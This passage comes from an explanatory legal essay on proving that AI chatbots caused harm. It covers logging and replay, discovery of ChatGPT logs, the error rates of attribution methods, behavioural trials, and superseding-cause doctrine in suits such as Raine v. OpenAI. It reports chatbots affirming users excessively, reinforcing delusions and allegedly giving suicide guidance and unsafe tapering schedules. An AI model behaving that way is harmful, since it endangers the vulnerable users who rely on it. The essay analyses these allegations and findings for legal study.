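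| E3 | The same, plus independent witnesses at other organisations | That a named person or firm was behind it |

The tiers would stop an investigator from treating a tidy log as proof of causation. But E3 is probably stricter than a civil court would be. If the pharmacy's own log shows that its instruction was missing, a judge would hardly need another firm to confirm it, because the pharmacy had no reason to invent evidence against itself.

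HANSARD is only a design so far. Sardianos and colleagues report no working version or test, so nobody knows how often its findings would be wrong or whether it would be practical for a busy service. It also works badly with a hosted model that the developer changes without notice, because replays may not represent the original event. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim. A search that finds no cause does not clear anyone either, because investigators can hold only a limited number of other events fixed.

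### Logging duties in Europe

Few firms have a legal duty to keep records like these. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* requires deployers of these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays to technical standards and national supervision. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A pharmacy's chat assistant may well fall into neither group.

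Even a firm that complies may not have the records needed for a replay. Article 12 requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and that list includes neither a model version nor a random seed. Six months is also a short time to keep records, because an injured person in England normally has three years to start a lawsuit.

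### Getting the records in a lawsuit

American claimants can obtain records through discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also provides for disclosure. The largest dispute over chat logs arose in the copyright suits that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). OpenAI had wanted to hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works.

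A claimant trying to prove causation also needs logs that include more than bad answers, because she cannot calculate from bad answers alone how often an assistant gives them. She may also want logs from before and after a safeguard was added. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs that ChatGPT had generated before the company added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An expert could compare such logs with later ones to estimate how much a filter helped, if the expert accounts for other changes made around the same time.

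A huge sample can still leave out important conversations. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the sample of 20 million chats excluded temporary and deleted ones. People may be more likely to delete the conversations that matter in an injury case.

A claimant may also not know what a developer can search in its training data. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. The publishers' lawyer alleged that the company had spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs for copyrighted content (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). If a claimant has no way of knowing that an index exists, her expert may spend months on influence scores when a keyword search would have found the documents.

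### Privacy and proof

A court can let the parties to a lawsuit read chat logs while keeping them from the public. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence over the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and the company wanted to keep the killer's ChatGPT logs sealed. On 3 December 2026, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California refused a "blanket" seal, partly because the media had already reported many of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

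OpenAI relied on British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month, and the provincial government opposed sealing. The company also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, an American law against disclosing users' messages, applied to ChatGPT. Corley allowed the parties to withhold advice on making explosives and other weapons. She refused a request to redact possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who had described herself as a struggling minor were a central issue.

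This seems a sensible way to separate material that is dangerous to publish from material that is merely embarrassing or private but bears on causation. But it is one trial judge's decision, and other courts do not have to follow it. Another company could also make a better argument that the Stored Communications Act applies, since the finding was that OpenAI had not shown that it did.

The privacy problem is different when the logs belong to people outside the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) explains that the magistrate judge in the copyright suits relied on the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting use of the logs. Removing names is less effective for long medical conversations, where an unusual illness and a few family details may identify someone. The woman with epilepsy would be asking for her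 own chat, so her privacy is no reason to withhold it from her. Her expert can estimate how often the assistant gives unsafe schedules by testing it with invented questions, without reading other patients' chats.

A pharmacy could also keep different records for different lengths of time. Model versions, sampling settings and copies of leaflets contain nothing about a customer's health, so the pharmacy could keep them for years. It could delete the chat sooner and keep only its hash, which HANSARD allows. If the woman had saved an exact copy of the chat, the hash would prove it genuine, but nobody could recover the chat from the hash alone.

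### Rewards for leaving no trace

Causation rules can encourage firms to keep less evidence. Suppose a developer can either host a model on its own servers, where it can log what people do, or release the parameters for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan points out that if a criminal uses the downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to show which model the criminal used. The developer may therefore face fewer successful claims if it chooses the riskier form of release.

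Some invented figures illustrate the incentive. Suppose an attack would cause $100 million of damage, and the developer must pay for every attack that victims can trace to its model. With the hosted model, there is a 1% chance of an attack and a 90% chance that victims can trace it, so the developer expects to pay $900,000. With the downloaded model, the chance of an attack doubles to 2% but the chance of tracing it falls to 20%, so the developer expects to pay only $400,000.

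Those figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule weakens the incentive because a court may find the riskier release careless. If a court would consider the hosted release careful and the open one careless, the developer can expect to pay nothing for hosting the model and $400,000 for releasing it openly, so it does better to host. But a negligence rule cannot help in the four-fifths of attacks that nobody can trace.

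Open release also helps claimants. Downloaded parameters do not change when the developer updates its service, so the exact version survives, and experts can test it without permission. It is harder to prove that somebody used that model. This would not be a problem in the epilepsy case, because the pharmacy would know which model it had installed and could log the chats itself.

The incentive extends to safety testing. Ramakrishnan notes that a firm can cite its tests as proof of care, but a claimant can use the same tests to show that the model causes harm and that the firm knew, which may expose the firm to punitive damages. He thinks strict liability would make this worse because evidence that a product is harmful would cost the firm more.

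American federal courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic records for a lawsuit. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the records, the court may presume that they were unfavourable to that party. But the duty to preserve records generally starts only when a firm has reason to expect a lawsuit, and it does little to help if the software never saved the record, as can happen with a random seed. Only a rule that applies before anyone is hurt, such as a requirement to log specific records, would reliably ensure that those records exist.

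### Expert evidence and error rates

A claimant who has the records still has to persuade a judge to admit her expert's analysis. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs experts in American federal courts, she must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
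- the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects, the US Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. These questions are guides, so a judge may admit a method without a known error rate, but the lack of one gives the other side an obvious objection.

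An attribution method can wrongly identify something as a cause or miss a real cause. An expert can calculate how often the deletion tests would make each error. Suppose the assistant gives 300 unsafe schedules per 1,000 answers, and the expert counts a change to the context as having an effect only if that number moves by more than 40. A change with no effect would appear to have one about 5% of the time. If a change lowered the rate to 200 per 1,000, she would miss the effect about once in 1,000 tests.

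Most other methods lack figures as useful as these:

| Method | What researchers have measured | Is there an error rate for a court? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning with part of the context changed | Variation between batches of answers | Yes, the expert can calculate one |
| Retraining with and without certain documents | Variation between random seeds | Yes, if she can afford enough training runs |
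| MAGIC, which replays training | Correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with retraining | Not directly, though she could derive one from further tests |
| TRAK and EK-FAC | Recall that varied widely with the test data | No general rate |
| Attribution graphs | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | No |
| Word-for-word search | Exact matches that anyone can check | Only for the match, not for its effect on the answer |
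| Asking a model trained to report its influences | 8–14% of influential passages missed, 21–38% of irrelevant ones blamed | Yes for passages like those tested, but it is high |

MAGIC's predictions can correlate closely with the results of retraining across many examples and still be wrong about one document, so the correlation can't be used as an error rate. A rate measured in one experiment may also not apply to another. TRAK's recall, for example, fell sharply just because more documents contained each fact.

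An expert can partly overcome this by testing her method on the pharmacy's own assistant. She could add leaflets that reruns have shown either to change its answers or to have no effect, and count how often the method tells the two kinds apart. Sardianos and colleagues similarly use text overlap and attribution scores only to decide what to test, and base causal claims on reruns.

The 5% error rate for deletion tests covers only chance variation between answers. If the pharmacy has lost the leaflet or the developer has replaced the model, an expert can run the test correctly and still fail the last part of Rule 702, because she has applied a reliable method to a different assistant from the one in the case.

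## Evidence that an output changed what a person did

An expert with good records can rerun the assistant but can't rerun the woman's decision, so the earlier worked example assumed how often people would come off their medicine too fast with and without the ten-day schedule. To replace those assumed rates, a court needs experiments on other people, and then evidence about how the woman in the example decided. A real case may also depend on whether an assistant's output changed what someone did. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a Seattle woman died after tapering her epilepsy medicine, and her parents, who say ChatGPT misled her, are suing OpenAI.

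### Medical decisions

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an Oxford-led trial in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and where to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The participants were not ill themselves, but the result is a good reason not to infer what a user decided from what a model can do alone. The control group is also the right kind for a lawsuit, because if the pharmacy's assistant had refused to answer, the woman would probably have looked elsewhere.

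In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised 12,498 online appointments at a hospital in Sichuan, offering patients a chatbot before half of them. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%.

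Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If the offer made no difference to the others, the effect on users was about six times as large, or 27 percentage points for prescriptions and 16 for tests. If these users would otherwise have had the same rates as everyone else, the chatbot raised the share who left without a prescription from 13% to 40%, so the probability of necessity is at least 27/40, or 0.68. For tests, the share rose from 23% to 39%, so the minimum is 0.41. The group figures would therefore support a finding that the chatbot caused a particular user to go without a prescription, but not that it caused a particular user's test.

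The users were younger and more often employed than other patients, so the assumption about their usual rates may be wrong. They also had a doctor between the advice and the treatment, while the woman with epilepsy had nobody in that position. The effects came mostly from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as health with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. For severe problems and high-stakes recommendations the figure was 60%, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. But people can follow advice to do what they had already planned. If 60% of people did what the chatbot recommended and 10% of people would have done it anyway,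 the probability of necessity is 0.83, but it falls to 0.33 if 40% would have done it anyway.

A claimant's testimony that an assistant was convincing is not enough to show that it changed what she did either. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, after talking to ChatGPT, to another participant or to nobody. They found ChatGPT's advice far more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 with ChatGPT, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since its results are consistent with ChatGPT changing the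 average donation by anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1 compared with no advice.

Users may not notice a dangerous answer. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about common health problems. Five of the answers were inaccurate, and between 11% and 36% of participants judged each of these accurate. The researchers labelled the answers themselves and measured only what people said they would do.

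### Persuasion

The largest experiments concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. People who talked to the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved about 12 points more on a 100-point agreement scale than people who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

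A language model can change a person's opinion without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with one about a neutral topic. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. People who had not supported the petition accounted for most of the effect on opinions, while people who already supported it accounted for most of the effect on signing.

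In the epilepsy case, the pharmacy could argue that the woman already wanted to stop her medicine, so the assistant did not persuade her to. But people who already want to do something may be the easiest to move to action, and a day-by-day schedule removes a practical obstacle. The experiments support this reply only by analogy. The researchers paid the participants and told the models to persuade them, and signing a petition is a much smaller step than stopping epilepsy medicine.

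### Loneliness, delusions and self-harm

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person a format (text or one of two voice styles) and a kind of topic. After adjustment for time spent chatting, the voice groups finished 0.03 to 0.04 points below the text group on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. All the groups became slightly less lonely, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain the change.

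The trial's most worrying result was that people who chatted longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers did not randomise how long people chatted, which ranged from an average of one minute a day to 28 minutes. Lonely people may have chatted more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it cannot account for a bereavement or a break-up in the second week.

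*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that included the missing comparison. Researchers assigned 183 people to either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which a model steered toward building relationships with users improved their mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than one steered away from doing so, but brought no lasting benefit.

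Trials of this size are unlikely to detect rare harms. If a chatbot triggered psychosis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 users would probably see no cases, so researchers have searched medical records instead. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of them and to bring on new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than among patients with psychosis who used chatbots for ordinary purposes.

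A similar search in Denmark covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to PsyPost. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the search found 38 patients for whom chatbots seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

These studies identify patients worth investigating, but they don't measure the effect of chatbot use. The Vanderbilt researchers selected patients whose notes described chatbot use as making them worse, so the group isn't independent evidence that it did. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for excessive agreement with users, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were probably growing too. The count also includes only cases where clinicians knew about the chats and recorded them, so the true number could be much higher.

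A chatbot that constantly agrees with its users could plausibly strengthen a delusion. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT affirmed what people were planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of psychiatric patients' use of language models, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Nobody could ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages suicide. A developer could, however, release a safer version to randomly chosen users first and compare their rate of crisis with the rate among users who receive it later.

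### Selection and coincidence

Counts of distressed users are weak evidence that a chatbot caused the distress. Bergson and colleagues quote OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites company data in which more than a million users show signs of severe distress. Neither figure shows how many of these users would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Many people start chatting because they are already unwell. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which 24 to 48.7% of users turned to language models for help with their mental health.

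Selection alone can make chatbots look harmful when they have no effect. Suppose 10% of people are vulnerable and have ten times everyone else's risk of a crisis, and 60% of them use chatbots heavily, compared with 20% of everyone else. A quarter of heavy users are then vulnerable, compared with about 5% of other people. Even if chatbots have no effect, heavy users would have crises at 2.2 times the rate of other people, which is enough to pass the courts' doubling test.

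Coincidence adds to the problem. OpenAI says that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, a figure that Chen and colleagues cite. Suppose the same 230 million people used a chatbot every week for a year, that 10 in every 100,000 of them died by suicide, and that the chatbot had no influence on any of them:

230,000,000 × 10/100,000 = 23,000 deaths

That is about 440 deaths a week among people who had used the chatbot within days of dying. If just one in a hundred of them had discussed suicide with it, their families would find about 230 disturbing conversations a year.

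The same arithmetic should also worry a developer. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, there would be 1,150 more deaths, too small a change to notice by counting deaths. For any one death, the group figures would give a probability of necessity of only 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. Every family that relied on those figures alone would lose, including the 1,150 whose relative would otherwise have lived. They would need evidence about the person who died.

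### One person's reasons

Timing can rule out a suspected cause that came after the harm began. If pharmacy records and leftover tablets show that the woman had halved her dose before she opened the chat, the assistant did not start the withdrawal. In Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, doctors diagnosed a 19-year-old man with psychosis before he began spending most evenings with an AI. The heavy use did not start his illness, but it could have interfered with his recovery. Timing is less informative when harm builds up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk in chatbot conversations rarely appears at a single tipping point, so an expert may have to compare weeks of messages with changes in the person's sleep, work and contact with other people.

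The content of the chat shows who introduced an idea. In the Sichuan experiment, patients mentioned general medicines in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot raised them in 58.9% of its replies. If the woman asked, "Can I do it in ten days?", the number came from her, though the assistant might have reassured her that it was safe. If the number first appeared in the answer and her remaining tablets match the schedule dose for dose, she almost certainly used the schedule. But she might already have decided to quit within two weeks and used it only to avoid working out the doses herself. Matching doses are therefore much weaker evidence that she needed the schedule than that she followed it.

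To find out whether she needed it, an expert has to look at what she wanted beforehand. Before people in the advice groups talked to anyone, Maier and colleagues asked them how much they would donate, and those first figures strongly predicted the final ones. In a lawsuit, old messages, internet searches and notes from medical appointments can similarly show what she wanted earlier, and can disprove a claim that the chat created the wish to stop.

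Her history may also reveal another cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on his psychosis, but the chatbot may have made it worse.

An expert should also check where else the woman could have found a ten-day schedule. Her browser history and messages from friends might show that she had already seen one, which would make the but-for test difficult to meet. If they don't, the assistant was probably her only source at the time, but she might still have searched elsewhere if it had refused. The expert can repeat the searches she would probably have made, preferably on archived pages from that week, and see whether they lead to a forum or a warning.

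Finally, a psychiatrist can try to reconstruct her state of mind from interviews and records. After a death this is called a psychological autopsy, and it relies heavily on relatives, who know the outcome and may blame themselves or somebody else. Experts also disagree. Two raters at Vanderbilt agreed only 83.3% of the time when they classified the part chatbots had played in the 28 psychosis cases. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients may tell a doctor they use a chatbot without disclosing what they told it, so the psychiatrist needs the chat itself. A reconstruction can rule out a motive that contradicts the records, but it remains an opinion about what somebody would have done. It would be more credible if the psychiatrist wrote down a prediction from the earlier records before learning what the woman did.

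### Would she have stopped anyway?

She probably would have stopped her medicine anyway. She had gone two years without a seizure, and she asked the assistant how to stop rather than whether to. This does not defeat her claim, because the assistant's mistake was the speed of the schedule it gave her. The court has to decide whether she would have come off the tablets in about ten days without that schedule.

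The invented rates gave a probability of 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3, that she would not have stopped fast anyway. Her message about a holiday in two weeks lowers that probability, because it gives her a reason of her own to hurry. If people who would have stopped fast anyway are three times as likely to write such a message, the odds fall to 7 to 9, a probability of 0.44. If she had also asked for the safest way to stop, and people who would have accepted a slower plan are four times as likely to ask this, the odds would rise to 28 to 9, a probability of 0.76, provided the two messages are independent clues.

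In the earlier three-link chain, replacing 0.70 with 0.76 raises the product from 0.455 to 0.49, still just short of one half. If she could base her claim on the bad answer itself, the two remaining links would give 0.57.

Nobody has measured how often people write such messages, so an expert who gave a court these ratios as facts would be overstating what she knows. The ratios are useful mainly for deciding what evidence to look for. One good piece of evidence is how the woman behaved the last time she received careful instructions. Doctors often introduce epilepsy medicines gradually, over several weeks. If the woman followed such a schedule to the day, even when she was impatient to drive again, she would probably have followed a three-month schedule for stopping too.

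## When a later decision relieves an earlier party of liability

If the woman would have accepted a slower schedule, the assistant's answer was a but-for cause of her broken hip. The pharmacy could still argue that the last decision was hers, because she is an adult, she counted out the tablets herself, and nobody forced her to trust the assistant. In many real lawsuits over chatbots, the defendant has a stronger version of this argument because the last decision was to commit suicide or to kill someone.

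### Intervening and superseding causes

An intervening cause is an act or event that follows the defendant's carelessness and helps cause the harm. If it relieves the defendant of liability, it is called a superseding cause, or in English law a *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "a new intervening act"). The carelessness is still a but-for cause of the harm, but the court decides that the defendant should not be liable for what someone else went on to do. Whether an intervening cause is superseding is therefore a question of proximate cause rather than factual causation.

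Most intervening causes do not relieve the earlier party of liability. Suppose the surgeon who repairs the woman's hip makes an ordinary mistake and she gets an infection. Courts generally hold whoever caused the original injury liable for the infection too, because people with broken hips need surgery and surgeons sometimes make mistakes.

In California, a defendant who blames a third party's later conduct has to prove that it was a superseding cause. Under the standard jury instruction, the defendant must show that:

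- the third party acted after the defendant did;
- a reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation;
- the defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the third party would act carelessly or wrongfully;
- the harm was of a different kind from the harm one could have expected from the defendant's conduct.

Suppose the woman sues the developer, and the developer blames the pharmacy for leaving out its instruction. This defense would probably fail, even though the pharmacy acted later. It is not extraordinary for a deployer to write incomplete instructions, and a developer with thousands of business customers has good reason to expect that some will. A seizure is also the kind of harm that unsafe advice about epilepsy medicine causes.

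The woman's own decision is an even weaker reason to relieve OpenAI of liability, since people ask for a schedule so that they can follow it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Seattle woman who died after tapering her epilepsy medicine allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule. If that is true, it would be odd to treat her use of the schedule as an independent act. A pharmacy would have a better argument that its customer acted independently if she had lost patience on the second day and thrown away the rest of her tablets.

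### When the later act is a suicide or a crime

Courts used to hold that a deliberate suicide or crime ended the earlier party's responsibility. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself about eight months later. The US Supreme Court held the railway not liable for his death, because nobody would expect a suicide to result from a train crash. In a 1910 Kentucky case, petrol leaked from a derailed tank car and exploded when a man struck a match. The court said the railway would be liable if he had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

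The older rule fits Hart and Honoré's observation that people pick out deliberate choices as causes. It works badly when the purpose of taking care was to guard against someone's deliberate choice. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator left his customer's house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The decorator had to pay for the stolen jewellery because the reason for locking the door was to prevent theft. The American Law Institute's second Restatement has the same rule, under which a later act, even a crime, does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

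Courts apply this reasoning to suicide when somebody had a duty to prevent it. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner the police knew was a suicide risk hanged himself in his cell. He was of sound mind, and the police argued that his free choice broke the chain of causation. The House of Lords disagreed, because a duty to prevent suicide would be worthless if the suicide itself always ruled out liability. But it halved the damages to reflect his part in his own death.

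Courts make another exception when the defendant's conduct produced the state of mind in which the person acted. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a man became severely depressed after a factory machine injured him, and he killed himself nearly six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the depression had caused it. California's rule, from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), is narrower. If the defendant was careless, the claimant must show that the carelessness caused a mental illness and that the illness led to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. A careless defendant is not liable if the person understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself, because the suicide was then an independent choice. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the claimant only has to show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

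Chatbot companies can argue that neither exception covers them. Unlike the police in *Reeves*, who had the prisoner locked in a cell, they have no control over their users' lives. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California refused to impose a duty on pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man without sending him to a psychiatrist. A chatbot that users confide in looks more like those pastors than like a hospital.

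But the pastors were accused of doing too little, whereas most of the families suing over chatbots allege that the software made things worse. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) may be a better comparison. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to reach him, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station, even though the station had only broadcast words and other people had decided how to act on them. The court reasoned that reckless driving by excited listeners was the risk that made the contest careless.

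### How specific the foresight must be

Both exceptions depend on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk beforehand. Lior worried that AI companies could escape liability because nobody predicted the details.

In California, it is enough that the general kind of accident was foreseeable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver left the road and hit a telephone booth with a man inside. The man saw the car coming but, by his account, could not get the door open. The companies responsible for the booth argued that they could not have foreseen such an accident. The Supreme Court of California sent the case to a jury, partly because a car had already hit an earlier booth in the same place. By the same reasoning, it is enough that a pharmacy could have foreseen unsafe advice about stopping medicines, even if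 it could not have foreseen a ten-day schedule.

Large numbers make harm easier to foresee in general and no easier to foresee in the particular case. Suppose a model answers a million questions a year about stopping medicines, and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous. The developer should expect about ten dangerous answers, and the probability of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

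The developer can be almost certain that somebody will get a dangerous answer without knowing who. Whether that foresight is enough for proximate cause depends on what the claimant says the developer did wrong. A food company can foresee that a contaminated batch will poison somebody, and it doesn't matter that it can't name the person. Similarly, if the claim is that the developer tested its model badly, this foresight should be enough. But it doesn't prove the developer was careless, because even careful knife manufacturers know that some customers will cut themselves.

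If the claim is that the company should have stepped in to protect or restrain one user, the company must have had some reason to worry about that user. In chatbot cases, a user may state plainly what he is about to do, and the company's computers will process the message within a second, but no employee may ever read it. A court could find that the company knew what the message said, that it should have known if it had monitored its service properly, or neither. That finding could affect the outcome more than any rule about suicide or crime.

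### How far the chatbot suits have got

In almost all the suits over deaths and violence, defendants have argued that a later decision relieves them of liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will be decided on causation and will depend heavily on the facts. So far, no court appears to have ruled on causation in any of these suits after hearing the evidence.

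| Case | The later act | Stage reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; the parties later settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A 16-year-old's suicide | Joined to the coordinated California cases |
| Coordinated California cases (JCCP 5431) | Suicides and a killing; some users survived | Twelve cases joined in February 2026, with more expected |
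| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A man's killing of his mother, then his suicide | In April 2026 a judge let the federal case continue alongside a state one |
| Florida State University shooting | A mass shooting | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | A mass shooting | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss |

A motion to dismiss is a poor test of causation. The judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A claimant who survives the motion still has to prove causation, and the judge may dismiss a claim for reasons unrelated to causation.

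### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. The companies argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Futurism reports that Judge Anne Conway found, at that early stage, that they had not explained why a language model's words count as speech. She dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let the claims over defective design and missing warnings go ahead. According to Mondaq, the parties settled before the court reached the merits of those claims. The case is therefore a precedent for what a family may try to prove, but the court did not decide whether an app can cause a suicide.

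The best-developed defence on causation is OpenAI's in *Raine*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family, gave him practical guidance on suicide and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal (2025), the company's main points were that Adam had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he said people he had asked for help ignored him. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, since its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm.

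These points support different legal arguments, some of which conflict. The years of suicidal thoughts matter to the but-for test because they make it more likely that Adam would have died even without ChatGPT. But he told ChatGPT about those thoughts, which makes it much harder to call his suicide unforeseeable. So if OpenAI shows that he was plainly at risk, it weakens its own argument that his death was an extraordinary event that should relieve it of liability.

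A defense based on the terms of use has a similar weakness, because a company that forbids users to ask about suicide has evidently foreseen that they will. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

The hundred referrals are better evidence, but they mostly help to show that the company took care. They could also suggest that the conversations pushed Adam towards help as well as away from it, but they don't show what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused every dangerous request. If someone receives a hundred referrals and five pieces of practical guidance, the guidance may matter more, and an expert would have to examine the conversation around each piece.

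Even if other people ignored Adam's cries for help, that does not help OpenAI much either. Their failure to respond and ChatGPT's replies could both be but-for causes of his death. Their silence would be a superseding cause only if it were extraordinary, and people often fail to recognise that a teenager is in danger.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. That is a fair point about evidence, and it applies equally to a count of referrals. Under the rule in *Tate*, if a jury found only carelessness, the family may also have to prove that ChatGPT caused a mental illness that took away Adam's control over what he did. A defence expert might read his long, articulate conversations as evidence of deliberate planning, which could weaken that claim. The family could answer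 that *Tate* was about people who cause distress in general, and that encouraging suicide is careless because somebody may then commit it. That would bring the case within the exception for cases where the harm is the very risk that made the conduct careless. This seems the more sensible way to treat a company whose product discusses suicide with its users, but no California court has yet said so.

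### The coordinated California cases

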